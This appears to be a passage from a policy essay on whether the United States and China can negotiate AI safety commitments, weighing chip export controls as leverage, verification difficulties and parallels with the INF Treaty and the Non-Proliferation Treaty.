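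Chinese doubts about American promises would make the trade still worse for Washington. Suppose the controls do China 10 units of harm, and Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they would remain or return after a deal. Beijing would then expect the deal to spare it only 3 units of harm, and would accept only commitments that harm it less than that. Those are likely to be steps it would have taken anyway.

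There is still a reasonable case for trying to trade export controls for a safety pact. Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider this, and China has repeatedly asked for the controls to be eased. Shared interest may be enough for the two countries to exchange test methods, but probably not for larger concessions, such as delaying the release of a profitable model or letting foreigners examine it. Iran accepted intrusive inspection only in return for sanctions relief. The controls may also give Washington less leverage as Huawei improves, so if it expects to trade them one day, it has a reason to do so early.

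Trading chips for commitments makes most sense if the United States releases the chips in small lots and China's commitments are demanding and can be checked by outsiders. For now, Singer has the better argument, because nobody has yet described such commitments in enough detail to negotiate over, and China's reluctance to buy the H200 means that small lots of second-tier chips would not be enough to secure them.

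Chinese official and state media sources don't propose the trade either. They treat the controls as a wrong to be corrected rather than as something to be lifted in exchange for promises about safety. A November editorial, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("US–China dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks"), called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It urged the two countries to cooperate first and keep competition within bounds. In September, Xi told Trump that they should each play to their strengths and not guard against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump").

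Yuyuan Tantian's agenda for the November round is more practical, and it does not mention chips. It proposes that the two sides first define a serious risk and a serious loss of control, since they can't coordinate until they agree on these. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country fails to report. The agenda also calls for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard. The account has links to the state, so the omission of chips may mean that Beijing is willing to keep AI talks separate from export controls. It could equally mean that Chinese negotiators raise export controls elsewhere in the same trade consultations.

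The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the talks should go beyond a reporting channel, which works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks they should next cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri sees American policy, rather than Chinese policy, as the main obstacle.

### Missiles, reactors and AI models

Even a government with good leverage and a believable offer would find AI harder to limit than the weapons in the earlier cases, partly because compliance is harder to verify. American inspectors could count the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed, and international inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that a company can copy in secret. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center but would learn little about what the chips were computing.

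Inspectors would learn more by testing the models themselves, but the science is young. Singer describes the tests in both countries as largely nonstandardized and points out that models change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. Tests can also reveal secrets. Singer thinks the two governments should not tell each other how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. Those limits are sensible, but each side would have to take some of the other's results on trust.

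A limit could also become outdated quickly. The INF Treaty banned missiles by range, and a missile's range does not increase in storage. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power that a lab could use to train one model. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, after two years a lab could stay within the cap while training a model that would have needed nine times the cap when the treaty was signed. Negotiators would have to keep revising the cap, and the INF Treaty took eight years to agree on.

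Another difference is that private companies build the leading AI models, whereas the Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and could order them destroyed. Bessent said in May that everything American companies were doing with the government on safety was voluntary. A president who promised Beijing that American labs would test or delay their models might need a new law to keep the promise. Singer wants officials to rely on the companies' expertise in the talks while allowing for their interests.

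China's government has more direct control, since companies there already have to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. Beijing might therefore find it easier than Washington to carry out an agreement on duties before release. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level, but that California could go first and help build trust. California can regulate companies that operate there, but it can't lift export controls, so it has nothing to offer China in return.

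The United States is also racing to build the technology it might want China to limit. It pressed Iran and North Korea to give up their nuclear programs without offering to reduce its own arsenal. Beijing would expect any serious limit on AI to apply to American labs as well. Moscow expected the same in 1987, and Reagan agreed to scrap American missiles too. But either country would lose far more by giving up an AI model than by giving up a missile like the Pershing II, which had no civilian use. Trump expects AI to bring new medical cures, and the leading companies are earning money from it.

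Rivals in a race can still cooperate to keep others out of it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while adding to their own arsenals, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. A US–China agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists would follow the same logic, and neither government would have to give up its lead or its hope of catching up. But it would probably require more of China, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download.
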